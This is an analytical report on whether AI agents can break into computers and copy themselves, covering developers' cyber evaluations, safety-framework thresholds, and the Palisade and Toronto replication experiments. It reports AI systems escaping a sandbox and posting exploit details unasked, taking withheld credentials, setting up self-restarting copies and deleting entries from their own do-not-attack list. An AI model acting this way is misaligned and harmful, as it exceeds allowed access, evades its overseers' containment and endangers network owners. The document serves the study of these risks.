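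None of the runs involved copying a model. On Zero Energy, a model could prove its success by recovering an administrator's credential. It did not have to move a file as large as a model's weights, find a GPU, start another agent or keep its access afterwards. It also had no internet connection, so it could not download weights or send them out.

The results are also indirect evidence about another requirement, obtaining a closed model's weights, because that involves breaking into a company that protects valuable research. But a real AI developer has a far larger network, with staff who monitor it. The agent would also have to get the weights out without anyone stopping the transfer, which was a weak point in the RepliBench results.

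Zero Energy also gives a rough idea of how fast an agent might spread. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, a copy that kept its machine for a week could attack about 11 similar networks, one after another. If each attack had a 10 percent chance of producing a new working copy, the number of copies would tend to grow. But a copy would probably work more slowly on captured hardware than on OpenAI's servers, and many of the networks it entered might have no machine able to run it. The calculation also depends on the copy surviving the whole week. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours, so if defenders removed each copy within an hour, it would not have time to finish even one such attack.

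## What developers report in their system cards

AI developers also test their own models' hacking skills and publish the results in system cards, which report a model's safety tests at release. The 2026 cards describe models that can reliably turn known software flaws into working attacks, but they contain much less about replication. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind once treated replication as a main concern in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangerous abilities a developer must look for. None of the three now has a separate capability threshold (a level of ability that would require stronger safeguards) for replication.

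### Anthropic's cyber tests

Anthropic gives detailed results for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. It tested the model on 35 of the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench, a public benchmark, running each task ten times. The model solved every task every time, so a much stronger model could not score higher. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about leading models.

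CyberGym tests whether a model can find and reproduce a known flaw in real open-source software, given a general description of the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83 percent of 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the description includes the kind of weakness to look for, CyberGym is a poor test of whether a model can find undiscovered flaws.

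Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to make a computer run an attacker's instructions. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes from the Firefox 147 browser and asked it to turn them into working exploits. It succeeded very reliably, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work on the same flaws.

Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes it started from, so the 250 trials show less variety than their number suggests. Still, picking out the weakest point is a useful skill for an intruder, who needs only one way in. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It used four flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

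The Firefox test also left out some of the browser's defences. The model attacked the part of Firefox that runs programs from websites, without the sandbox that normally contains an attacker who has taken over that part. Succeeding in the test was therefore not the same as taking control of somebody's computer.

External partners, whom Anthropic does not name in its account of the cyber tests, tried an early version of the model on longer attacks. It was the first model to complete their simulated attack on a company network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial system. It could escape from sandboxes with known flaws or configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of one that was up to date and properly configured. An agent confined by a careful developer would have to escape a well-maintained sandbox before it could look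 for neglected machines to break into.

Anthropic reported in June that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as writing exploits, though much better than Claude Opus 4.8. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on most of them, including a newer benchmark called ExploitGym. Anthropic describes ExploitGym as a test of exploiting 898 real flaws that developers have since patched. Four academic institutions built it, with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

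Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that November's Mythos 5.2 was better at finding flaws and less inclined to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. The sandbox result concerns the model's inclination to escape, not its ability to do so.

### Epoch AI's review of the Mythos models

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which had tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic before release, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*

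The review found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws and well ahead of GPT-5.5. The two models looked similar on many benchmarks because both scored close to the maximum.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview had made a practical difference to finding flaws. The number of publicly reported flaws rose sharply after Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, but spending on the search also rose, so the increase alone does not show that the model was better than older ones. A fair comparison would give an older model the same budget and the same software to search.

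flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticises the evidence more harshly. Anthropic's publicity referred to thousands of previously unknown flaws, but the cyber section of the 244-page system card gives no count. It also leaves out how severe the flaws were and how often the model reported one that did not exist. Anthropic had a good reason not to list flaws that nobody had fixed yet. That reason does not extend to the rate of false reports, which it could have published without helping an attacker.

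For self-replication, the clear gain in exploitation matters more than the doubt about discovery. An agent doesn't need to find a new flaw if enough suitable machines are missing security updates, and it can reuse an exploit on every machine with the same weakness. Finding new flaws becomes important when targets are fully patched, or when defenders respond to an outbreak by patching the flaw it uses.

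Epoch AI expected its conclusions to hold for Mythos 5 too. The review predates Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra models, so its comparison of the two companies is out of date.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber abilities. It gave selected companies and open-source projects access through Project Glasswing to help them secure their software. Automated classifiers monitored their use for several kinds of activity, and Anthropic gave developing computer worms as an example of a prohibited use. The classifiers raised alerts but did not block anything, because Anthropic had vetted the users and wanted them to be able to do security work.

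Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber task, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so users get roughly the older model's abilities on such tasks.

Anthropic has since widened access to the less restricted version. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company built Mythos 5 into security products that give users a specific result, such as a patch or an alert. This is less risky than direct access because the user cannot steer the model towards an attack. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2 directly, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

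Anthropic says cyber evaluations normally run without the safeguards that protect released models, so a published score can be far higher than most customers would get from the same model. The scores also don't measure how well the safeguards would work against somebody trying to build a worm with Fable.

### Risk ratings from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI formally rates its models' cyber ability. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, was its first to reach "Critical". During testing, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out this level.

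According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Neither the Zero Energy results nor Irregular's tests support a claim that broad.

The rating is also too coarse to show progress above the threshold. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to take over Zero Energy was less than half of GPT-6 Astra's.

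Google DeepMind instead estimates how much a model could reduce the cost of a high-impact cyberattack, according to its 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. It worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several example attacks, then considered where AI might reduce that cost. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside record of Google's document, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber ability but not the critical level above it.

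Google's measure is weak evidence about whether an agent could spread by itself, because a model could make attacks much cheaper while a person still directed them. Models' hacking skills also improved quickly during 2026, so the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak evidence about its successor, Gemini 4.

| Model | Cyber results | Outside testers | Reported risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100% on Cybench, 83% on CyberGym | AISI, METR, Epoch AI and unnamed partners | Alignment risk "very low" |
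| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | At or above Mythos 5 on internal tests | METR | Alignment risk "low" |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | Better at finding flaws | METR and AISI | Alignment risk "low" |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 100% on Irregular's network attacks, 52% on evasion | Irregular and AISI | Cyber ability "Critical" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Took over Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs | AISI | Cyber ability "Critical" |
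| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reached Google's alert threshold | | Cyber ability below the critical level |

The ratings in the last column are not comparable. Anthropic's alignment rating covers the risk of catastrophic harm from a model's own misaligned behaviour, given the precautions in place, while OpenAI and Google rate what a model can do. A model could therefore have Critical cyber ability and still pose a low alignment risk.

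### Replication in the safety frameworks

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, made early signs of autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. Version 2, from 2024, replaced the trigger with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities in general. A model that reached it would need further evaluation but would not automatically need the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 in February 2026 and assessed Mythos Preview under it for four threats. Two concern help with chemical or biological weapons. The others are sabotage by an AI system with access to sensitive assets, and AI that dramatically speeds up research and development. An agent that copied itself might contribute to the sabotage threat, but the ability to replicate is not a threshold.

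OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally covered replication under model autonomy, one of its tracked categories, which have capability thresholds with required safeguards. In 2025 the company moved replication to a research category. These categories cover possible severe risks that OpenAI does not think meet its criteria for tracking yet.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also no longer has a separate section for autonomy. The first version, published in 2024, included autonomy among its four areas of risk. Its critical level for autonomy described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, divides the April 2026 version into two sections, one on misuse and the other on machine learning research and misalignment. The second section has capability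 levels for research ability and for stealth and awareness of the model's own situation.

The companies have reasons for preferring other thresholds. Anthropic wants to put more weight on a model's overall risk and less on whether it has crossed a particular threshold. It also says that it revised its sabotage threshold to match the main threat more closely. A model working inside an AI company may already have access to sensitive systems, so it could do serious damage without copying itself. OpenAI separates tracked categories from research categories, which lets it study a risk without attaching safeguards to a threshold it considers immature.

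Replication tests have also become less useful as a trigger. The Fudan experiments suggest that by early 2025, a model small enough to run on a good personal computer could already copy itself to a prepared container. Almost every leading model would pass that test today, including many that could not keep themselves running for a day outside the laboratory.

These are good arguments against the old thresholds, but they don't justify having no threshold at all. A harder one could require an agent to break into defended machines, install copies that make further copies, and keep them running while people try to remove them. Cyber ratings cover only the first of these. The change also came at an awkward time, because models were quickly getting better at breaking in. RepliBench's public scores are out of date too, so no regular public measurement covers the whole set of skills.

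A threshold also makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a developer stops testing something. A company without one can still run replication tests, but readers have little reason to expect it to publish the results.

### Evidence about autonomy

The tests Anthropic calls autonomy tests mostly measure skill at AI research. The tasks given to Mythos Preview included making programs run faster, training models and improving forecasts. It exceeded the level Anthropic had set as equivalent to eight hours of expert work on every task that had one, so the tests could no longer show that its abilities fell short of the threshold. The outside assessment of its autonomy also used AI research tasks.

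Anthropic therefore relied largely on what its staff had seen while using the model. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its harness. They reported that it was weak at, among other things, managing ambiguous tasks over a week and checking its own work.

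In one example, the model mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and told a user that the run had finished. This kind of error would be a serious problem for a replicating agent, which could leave its original machine too early if it confused a planned copy with a working one. However, the example dates from the spring, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the threshold for automated research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had treated a doubling of the pace of progress as the relevant mark. Mowshowitz agrees with most of the company's risk decisions but thinks they ultimately depend on impressions.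 Even this numerical threshold is hard to apply, and a threshold for something as varied as replication would be no easier.

The incident closest to replication in the Mythos Preview card occurred in a behavioural test and is reported outside the cyber and autonomy sections. A simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model worked out a multi-step attack that gave it broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services. It sent the message and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites.

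This shows that the model could get past at least one real restriction when told to try, but not that it could have copied out its own weights. Anthropic explains that the sandbox was separate from the system that held the weights, and that the model did not demonstrate that it could reach them or any internal company system.

In other cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview obtained credentials that Anthropic had withheld, including some for its source-control systems and for the service that gives programs access to its models. A credential for that service could keep an agent's harness running on another machine, but only until Anthropic noticed and revoked it. None of these incidents involved an agent setting up a copy.

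Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, after models broke into real systems during cyber evaluations. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty. The assessment covers its models' behaviour as a whole, so the change does not show whether they had become more likely or more able to replicate.

### What the cards leave unmeasured

The system cards give no probability that a leading closed model could take its own weights from its developer and start a working copy elsewhere. Testing this would require a realistic imitation of the company's internal network, with staff watching for intruders and a large file for the model to remove. Developers have good reasons to keep the details secret, since thieves could use them too. They could still report whether they ran the test, how many attempts they allowed and how far the model got.

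Success rates on unmonitored cyber ranges also don't show how long a copy would survive. The network that Mythos Preview took over in outside testing for Anthropic had no active defences, and Anthropic limited its conclusion to small company networks with weak security.

Scores can also understate ability. The outside testers had little time to measure Mythos Preview's skill at AI research, and Anthropic says that late in its evaluation process it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

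The products built on a model can also change after the main tests. OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card on September 29, almost four weeks after release, to cover "dots", which it describes as always-on agents. OpenAI says these agents rely on existing abilities, but an agent that runs continuously has more chances to retry a failed step than one that stops after each conversation. Neither a cyber rating nor a score on short tasks measures what an agent could do with that extra time.

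## Two experiments in which agents broke in and copied a model

In May and June 2026, two research groups reported experiments that tested the break-in and the copying together. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, told agents to take over a machine and install a working model on it. A group based mainly in Toronto released an AI-driven worm in a simulated company network and let it spread for a week. Agents often succeeded in both experiments, but they were attacking undefended machines with planted flaws. Palisade counted a copy only if the model's full weights reached the new machine, while in the main Toronto runs the worm copied only its harness.

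### Palisade's test

Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 trials at Palisade. In the main test, an agent on one machine had to break into a second machine, which ran a web application with a single easy flaw. The prompt named the target but not the flaw, and nobody helped the agent once the trial began.

The researchers recorded how far each run got through eight milestones. Four covered the break-in, from finding the application to gaining administrator rights. The other four covered copying the model: finding its files, getting the weights onto the target, starting the model there and receiving an answer from it. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests, whether or not it could then attack another machine.

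Four of the ten models were open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and agents built on them copied their own weights. Agents built on the six closed models installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, the largest of the four.

| Model | Gained administrator rights | Made a working copy | Made a working copy, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
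| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | 45 of 47 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77 of 85 | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34 of 36 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
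| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

### Better copying, not better hacking

Claude Opus's success rate rose from 6 percent with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This improvement drew more attention than any other result. OpenAI's models went from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4 over about the same period.

Almost all of this improvement was in moving a very large file and getting a model running on an unfamiliar machine, not in hacking. Opus 4 broke into the target in all 36 of its runs, but it got the weights onto the machine in only 8 and ended with a working copy in 2. GPT-5.1 gained administrator rights in 77 of 85 runs but never produced a copy. Even the older closed models nearly always managed the break-in, so the test could not show whether newer ones had become better at hacking.

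It is a little surprising that the older closed models failed at this, since the Fudan agents had copied themselves to prepared containers by early 2025. Those agents had scripts for launching their models, which may explain some of the difference.

The open-weight models had more trouble breaking in. Qwen3.6-27B gained administrator rights in 58 percent of its runs, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.4, but both succeeded in 33 percent of runs overall, because more of GPT-5.4's runs failed while starting the copied model. GPT-5.4 had to install a model of about 119 gigabytes, while Qwen3.6-27B copied its own smaller weights and used a different harness. The matching scores are therefore weak evidence that the two models were equally capable.

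The rates are also fairly imprecise because each model had only 36 runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 90 percent for Opus 4.6 and from 20 to 50 percent for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 was clearly better, but a ten-point change in either rate could be due to chance.

### The effect of leaving out refusals

Agents refused the task in 517 (45 percent) of the 1,153 runs that Air and colleagues list. The published success rates exclude these runs. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 33 to 15 percent. Opus 4.6 seldom refused, and its rate drops only from 81 to 72 percent. Qwen3.6-27B ties with GPT-5.4 when refusals are excluded, but its success rate is nearly twice as high when they count as failures.

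Leaving out the runs in which models refused makes sense for a study of capability, but the remaining runs may not be a fair sample. The researchers used 22 versions of the prompt, and the versions that models accepted might have been easier or harder to carry out than the ones they refused.

Refusals matter more when copies have to make further copies, because a copy that refuses produces no further copies, just like one that fails. In the last stage of Palisade's chain tests, agents refused in 327 of 421 runs and made six working copies. That is 6 percent of the runs without a refusal but only 1.4 percent of all runs. At the overall rate, a copy would need about 70 attempts to replace itself, compared with about 16 when counting only runs without a refusal.

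Refusals are an unreliable way to slow a worm, though. The same model refused none of its 114 runs in the previous stage. The researchers attribute the later increase in refusals to the name of one target, which appeared in the prompt.

### Copies that made further copies

Palisade tested recursive replication in two ways. In the larger test, the researchers saved the state of a machine on which an agent had set up a working copy, then used it as the starting point for many attempts on a new target. They did this twice, for three stages in all, and the target at each stage had a different kind of flaw. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in 19 percent of runs at the first stage, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third.

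The model gained administrator rights in 64 percent of runs at the first stage and in about 95 percent at each later one. It got the weights onto the target about equally often at every stage, but the copied model was less likely to start and answer at the later stages. All nine transfers at the first stage led to a working copy, compared with 10 of 22 at the second and 6 of 16 at the third. One possible reason is that the later agents were copying from machines that another agent had set up and may have left in an unusual state.

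At these rates, if an agent had only one attempt at each stage, a chain of three copies would occur in about one of every 900 runs, although a real agent could attempt a stage more than once.

The other test was a continuous run on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Air and colleagues gave one prompt to an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its own weights, harness and prompt onto it, and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy in Finland did the same to the Indian one. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened. The researchers ended the experiment there, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

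This run is the clearest public demonstration of recursive replication by break-in, because each copy ran on its own hardware with its own weights. But one run is not enough to estimate a success rate. At the 33 percent that Qwen3.6-27B achieved in the main test, three successes in a row would happen about 4 percent of the time. The result may have been luck, or the conditions may have suited the model better than those in the main test.

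### What Palisade supplied

The targets were much easier to attack than most real ones because they lacked the usual protections, such as a web application firewall or intrusion detection software. Once an agent exploited the flaw, it could take control of the whole machine almost immediately. An intruder in a real web application would usually need further steps to do that.

The agents also didn't have to find their targets. In the run across four machines, the researchers made each new target appear under the same name, so the same prompt worked at each step. Palisade did not test whether agents could find vulnerable machines on the internet.

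Every target had suitable hardware as well. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100s, which are powerful data-centre GPUs, and each smaller model ran on one A100, an older kind. Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small share of servers reachable from the internet have such GPUs. The Toronto group estimates that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them large enough for the model it used. But many of these GPUs sit together in large data centres, where an intruder may not be able to reach them.

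The prompt told the agents to break in and copy the model. For the open-weight models, it also told them to start a second agent to do the copying, so they did not have to work out how to divide the task themselves. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether a model would try to replicate without being asked.

For the closed models, the most important limit is that they copied a different model instead of themselves. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, it left behind a Qwen model that was much worse at the same task, so a chain that began with Opus would have Qwen's success rate after the first hop.

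Palisade's widely reported projection comes from a public simulator that extends its measured success rates and copying times to an unlimited supply of targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours in this scenario, doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers describe this as an upper limit, since real agents would have to find their own targets and stronger defences would stop most attempts. Even this upper limit assumes that every copy is as capable as Opus, and none of the copies in the experiment were.

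The test may have understated the models' abilities, because Palisade used general-purpose harnesses and did not tune them or the models for replication. The newest closed model it tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra models. The current leading models would probably do better on the same targets.

### A worm in a mixed network

The Toronto experiment used much more varied targets. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built a network of 33 virtual machines. Twenty-five were servers or workstations running ordinary versions of Linux, four ran Windows, and four imitated connected devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some were documented flaws in particular programs, including several that real attackers had used in major incidents.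 Others were general mistakes, such as poor configuration, that an agent could not look up.

The worm started as one agent on a machine inside the network. It had to find the other machines and work out how to attack them, although the researchers gave it a limited login for a few. The agent ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. The researchers did not retrain the model, and they withheld its name to make the worm harder to reproduce.

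They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, the worm correctly identified the weaknesses of 31.3 machines, gained administrator rights on 23.1 and started a new agent on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations of copies, and the average was about five. The agents could alter their own logs, so the researchers also inspected every machine independently to confirm the break-ins and copies.

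The paper says in summary that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, which is slightly too high. The worm exploited 23.1 of the 33 machines, or 70 percent. The 73.8 percent figure is the share it exploited of the 31.3 machines whose weakness it had identified.

Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up published information about these flaws, and it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. A model can therefore use flaws published after its training, and organisations that take weeks to install updates would remain exposed during those weeks.

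### Success rates at each stage

Individual attempts often failed. The agents identified the right weakness in 82 percent of attempts and copied themselves to 88 percent of the machines they had taken over. Breaking in was the hardest stage, with a success rate of 44 percent. In two thirds of the failed break-ins, the agent chose a suitable attack but made mistakes in carrying it out. Guan and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the small model's modest coding ability, so a stronger model would probably fail less often.

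Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter about AI research, gave somewhat different figures for the Toronto worm. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) put the success rates of the three stages at about 80, 53 and 88 percent. He multiplied these to get a success rate of about 37 percent for a full attack, a figure that does not appear in the paper.

Clark's 53 percent is between the paper's two break-in rates, 52 percent for documented flaws and 55 percent for general weaknesses. These rates are averages over machines, so each machine counts equally no matter how many times agents attacked it. Replacing 53 percent with the 44 percent rate over all attempts lowers the product to about 32 percent. In the paper's breakdown by machine, agents gained administrator rights in 337 of 996 attempts. If 88 percent of those led to a copy, about 30 percent of all attempts succeeded. Clark's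 estimate is therefore a little high as a success rate per attempt.

Even with that success rate, the worm spread to well over half the machines because it could keep trying. It averaged about two attempts per machine in each run, with many more on the difficult ones. Across all the runs, it broke into one machine in only 1 of 54 attempts and into another in all 15. The worm lost only time when an attempt failed, because no one was watching for it.

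### The help the worm received

The Toronto researchers gave their worm a great deal of help in advance, as anyone designing a worm can. Their harness guided the model through each phase of an attack, gave it expert advice suited to the situation, let the agents share what they learned and included ready-made tools for copying the worm. Without those tools, the agents repeatedly made errors when setting up their software on a new machine, so the 88 percent success rate reflects the researchers' engineering as well as the model's skill.

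This help is realistic if a criminal or a government is building a worm, since the designers would build the tools once and include them in every copy. It is less realistic for an agent that starts replicating on its own initiative, which would have to build the tools itself or manage without them.

The worm also didn't have to acquire its own computing power. Five of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs, but in the main runs they had none. Instead, a pool of 30 GPUs outside the simulated network ran the model for all 15 experiments at once, so the agents could spread to a new machine without installing the model there.

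Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately, on machines with real GPUs. They gave the agent administrator rights at the start, so it did not have to break in. In 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent), the agent installed the model, started it and launched a new agent that used it. Copying only the harness worked in 30 of 32 attempts.

These results suggest roughly how many full copies a complete worm might have made. In the main runs, agents took control of the machines designated as having GPUs 56 times, an average of 3.7 times per run. If they had then installed the model 69 percent of the time, two or three machines per run would have held a full copy, and the other infected machines would have depended on them.

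The shared pool may also have affected the worm's speed. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. The number of infected machines at first grew at a steady rate instead of accelerating as more copies spread, possibly because the pool stayed the same size while the number of agents grew. But the pool also gave the first agent more computing power than a single captured GPU would have, and the researchers warn that a worm starting with one GPU might be slower.

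### Copies that were hard to remove

Neither group set out to test persistence, but the Toronto researchers saw some signs of it. In two cases, an agent arranged for its copy to restart automatically if something stopped it. Nobody had asked for this, and the harness did not reward it. The researchers removed these arrangements when they found them. They also left out features that would have hidden the worm, so it did little to avoid detection.

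In another run, Guan and colleagues accidentally packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The agents found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every agent by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and infected much of the network again. The researchers excluded this run from their results. It is a poor guide to how fast the worm would normally spread, but it shows that removing all but one working copy may achieve little if the machines are still vulnerable.

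Agents also altered their own code. The researchers had given them a list of machines not to attack, and several times an agent removed its intended target from the list. Controls outside the virtual machines blocked these attacks, and the worm never left the laboratory. A limit built into a worm's own software would therefore be an unreliable way to contain it.

### How the experiments fit together

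| | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Four web applications, each with one easy flaw | 33 varied machines with planted weaknesses |
| Finding the next target | Researchers supplied it | Agents searched a small network |
| What a copy contained | Weights, harness and prompt | Harness only in the main runs |
| Where the copy's model ran | On the captured machine | On a shared pool of GPUs |
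| Longest chain | Three copies | Seven generations |
| Speed | 30 to 60 minutes per copy | About five days to reach half the network |
| Harness | General-purpose | Built for the worm |
| Active defenders | None | None |

Palisade provides the better evidence that an agent can make a complete copy of itself on a machine it has broken into, while the Toronto study is better evidence that agents can find and exploit many kinds of weakness and that retries can make up for a high failure rate. Neither group showed an agent searching a network for a machine with a GPU, breaking into it and installing its own weights there, all in one run. It is plausible that one agent could already do all of this, because each study covers some of what the other leaves out and both groups succeeded with fairly small open-weight models.

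Air and colleagues conclude that autonomous self-replication is "no longer hypothetical", and the Toronto group describes self-sustaining AI threats in similar terms. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) described Palisade's work as reportedly the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. Palisade's researchers claim only to be the first to show an agent exploiting a target and then transferring its own weights there. The distinction matters because the Fudan agents had already copied themselves to places they could access.

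In this narrower sense, the claim is justified. An agent built on a model that anyone can download broke into a machine, copied itself there and started the copy, which then did the same, with no human help after the first prompt. The claim holds regardless of how often this works or how easy the targets were.

The phrase is misleading if it suggests that such agents could spread through ordinary networks. Uuk and colleagues reviewed only earlier studies and found that none had shown sustained replication past a realistic series of obstacles, including the need to acquire resources and evade detection. The 2026 experiments added the break-in and, in Palisade's case, the use of captured hardware. They did not test whether agents could evade detection, and the longest chain of full copies lasted less than three hours.

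Outside experts mostly accepted the results but disagreed with the more dramatic interpretations. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called Palisade's agent "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence agreed that self-replication was no longer purely theoretical but considered it less urgent than ransomware or stolen passwords. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less impressive results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

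David Lie, a professor at the same university who was not directly involved, was more worried about the Toronto worm. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, he called the work a "wake-up call" and urged researchers to develop countermeasures quickly. His concern is compatible with O'Reilly's scepticism, because many organisations have neglected machines and little monitoring. The Toronto network was an extreme case, since every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, but real attackers regularly exploit the same kinds of weaknesses.

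## How close downloadable models are to the leading ones in hacking

The models best at hacking are closed, so an agent would have to steal their weights from the developer before it could copy them. In Palisade's experiment, even Claude Opus 4.6 could only install a weaker Qwen model. For now, a self-replicating agent's hacking skill is therefore limited mainly by that of the best open-weight models. In 2026 these were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models, but the most capable open-weight models were too large to run on most computers.

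### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated it soon afterwards and concluded that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

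CAISI ran two hacking benchmarks. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of possible milestones the model reaches, from triggering a crash to running an attacker's own instructions. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks.

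| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI combined these results with older ones from the Cybench and CVE-Bench benchmarks to put models on a single scale. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. If *p* is the probability that a model solves a task, the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), depend only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. A model rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving any given task.

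A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 10 to 1 and it succeeds 91 percent of the time. If the weaker model succeeds only 10 percent of the time, the stronger one succeeds 53 percent of the time. The probability of success rises roughly tenfold only on tasks the weaker model almost never solves, although The Decoder described 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task.

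The combined score hides differences between hacking skills. Mythos Preview did best on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 did best on CTF-Archive. GLM-5.2's score was 81 percent of Opus 4.8's on the capture-the-flag tasks but only 56 percent on ExploitBench, so calling it "similar to Opus 4.6" may overstate some of its skills and understate others.

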